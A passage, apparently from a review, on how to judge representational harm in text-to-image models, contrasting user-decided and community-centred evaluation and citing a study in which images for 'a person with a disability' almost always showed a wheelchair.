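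Eschner and colleagues leave the decision to the person using the tool because a fixed list can't anticipate every social and cultural context. Wan and colleagues put more weight on the people the images depict. They argue that researchers should explain which social harm they are studying, describe how their own backgrounds may affect their views, and involve the affected communities. The two positions are compatible when the user belongs to the affected group or consults its members. Otherwise, Eschner and colleagues' approach leaves the decision to someone who may not recognize the harm.

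For example, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues followed up an earlier study in which focus groups had criticized image models for reducing disabilities to a few stock figures. They found a wheelchair in nearly 100% of the images for "a person with a disability". Many disabled people use wheelchairs, so no single picture is wrong, and an evaluator might dismiss the link as an obvious entanglement. The harm appears only across the whole set, which leaves out people with hearing loss, chronic illness or other disabilities that don't involve a wheelchair. The focus groups could explain why this omission matters, and the count showed how extreme the pattern was.
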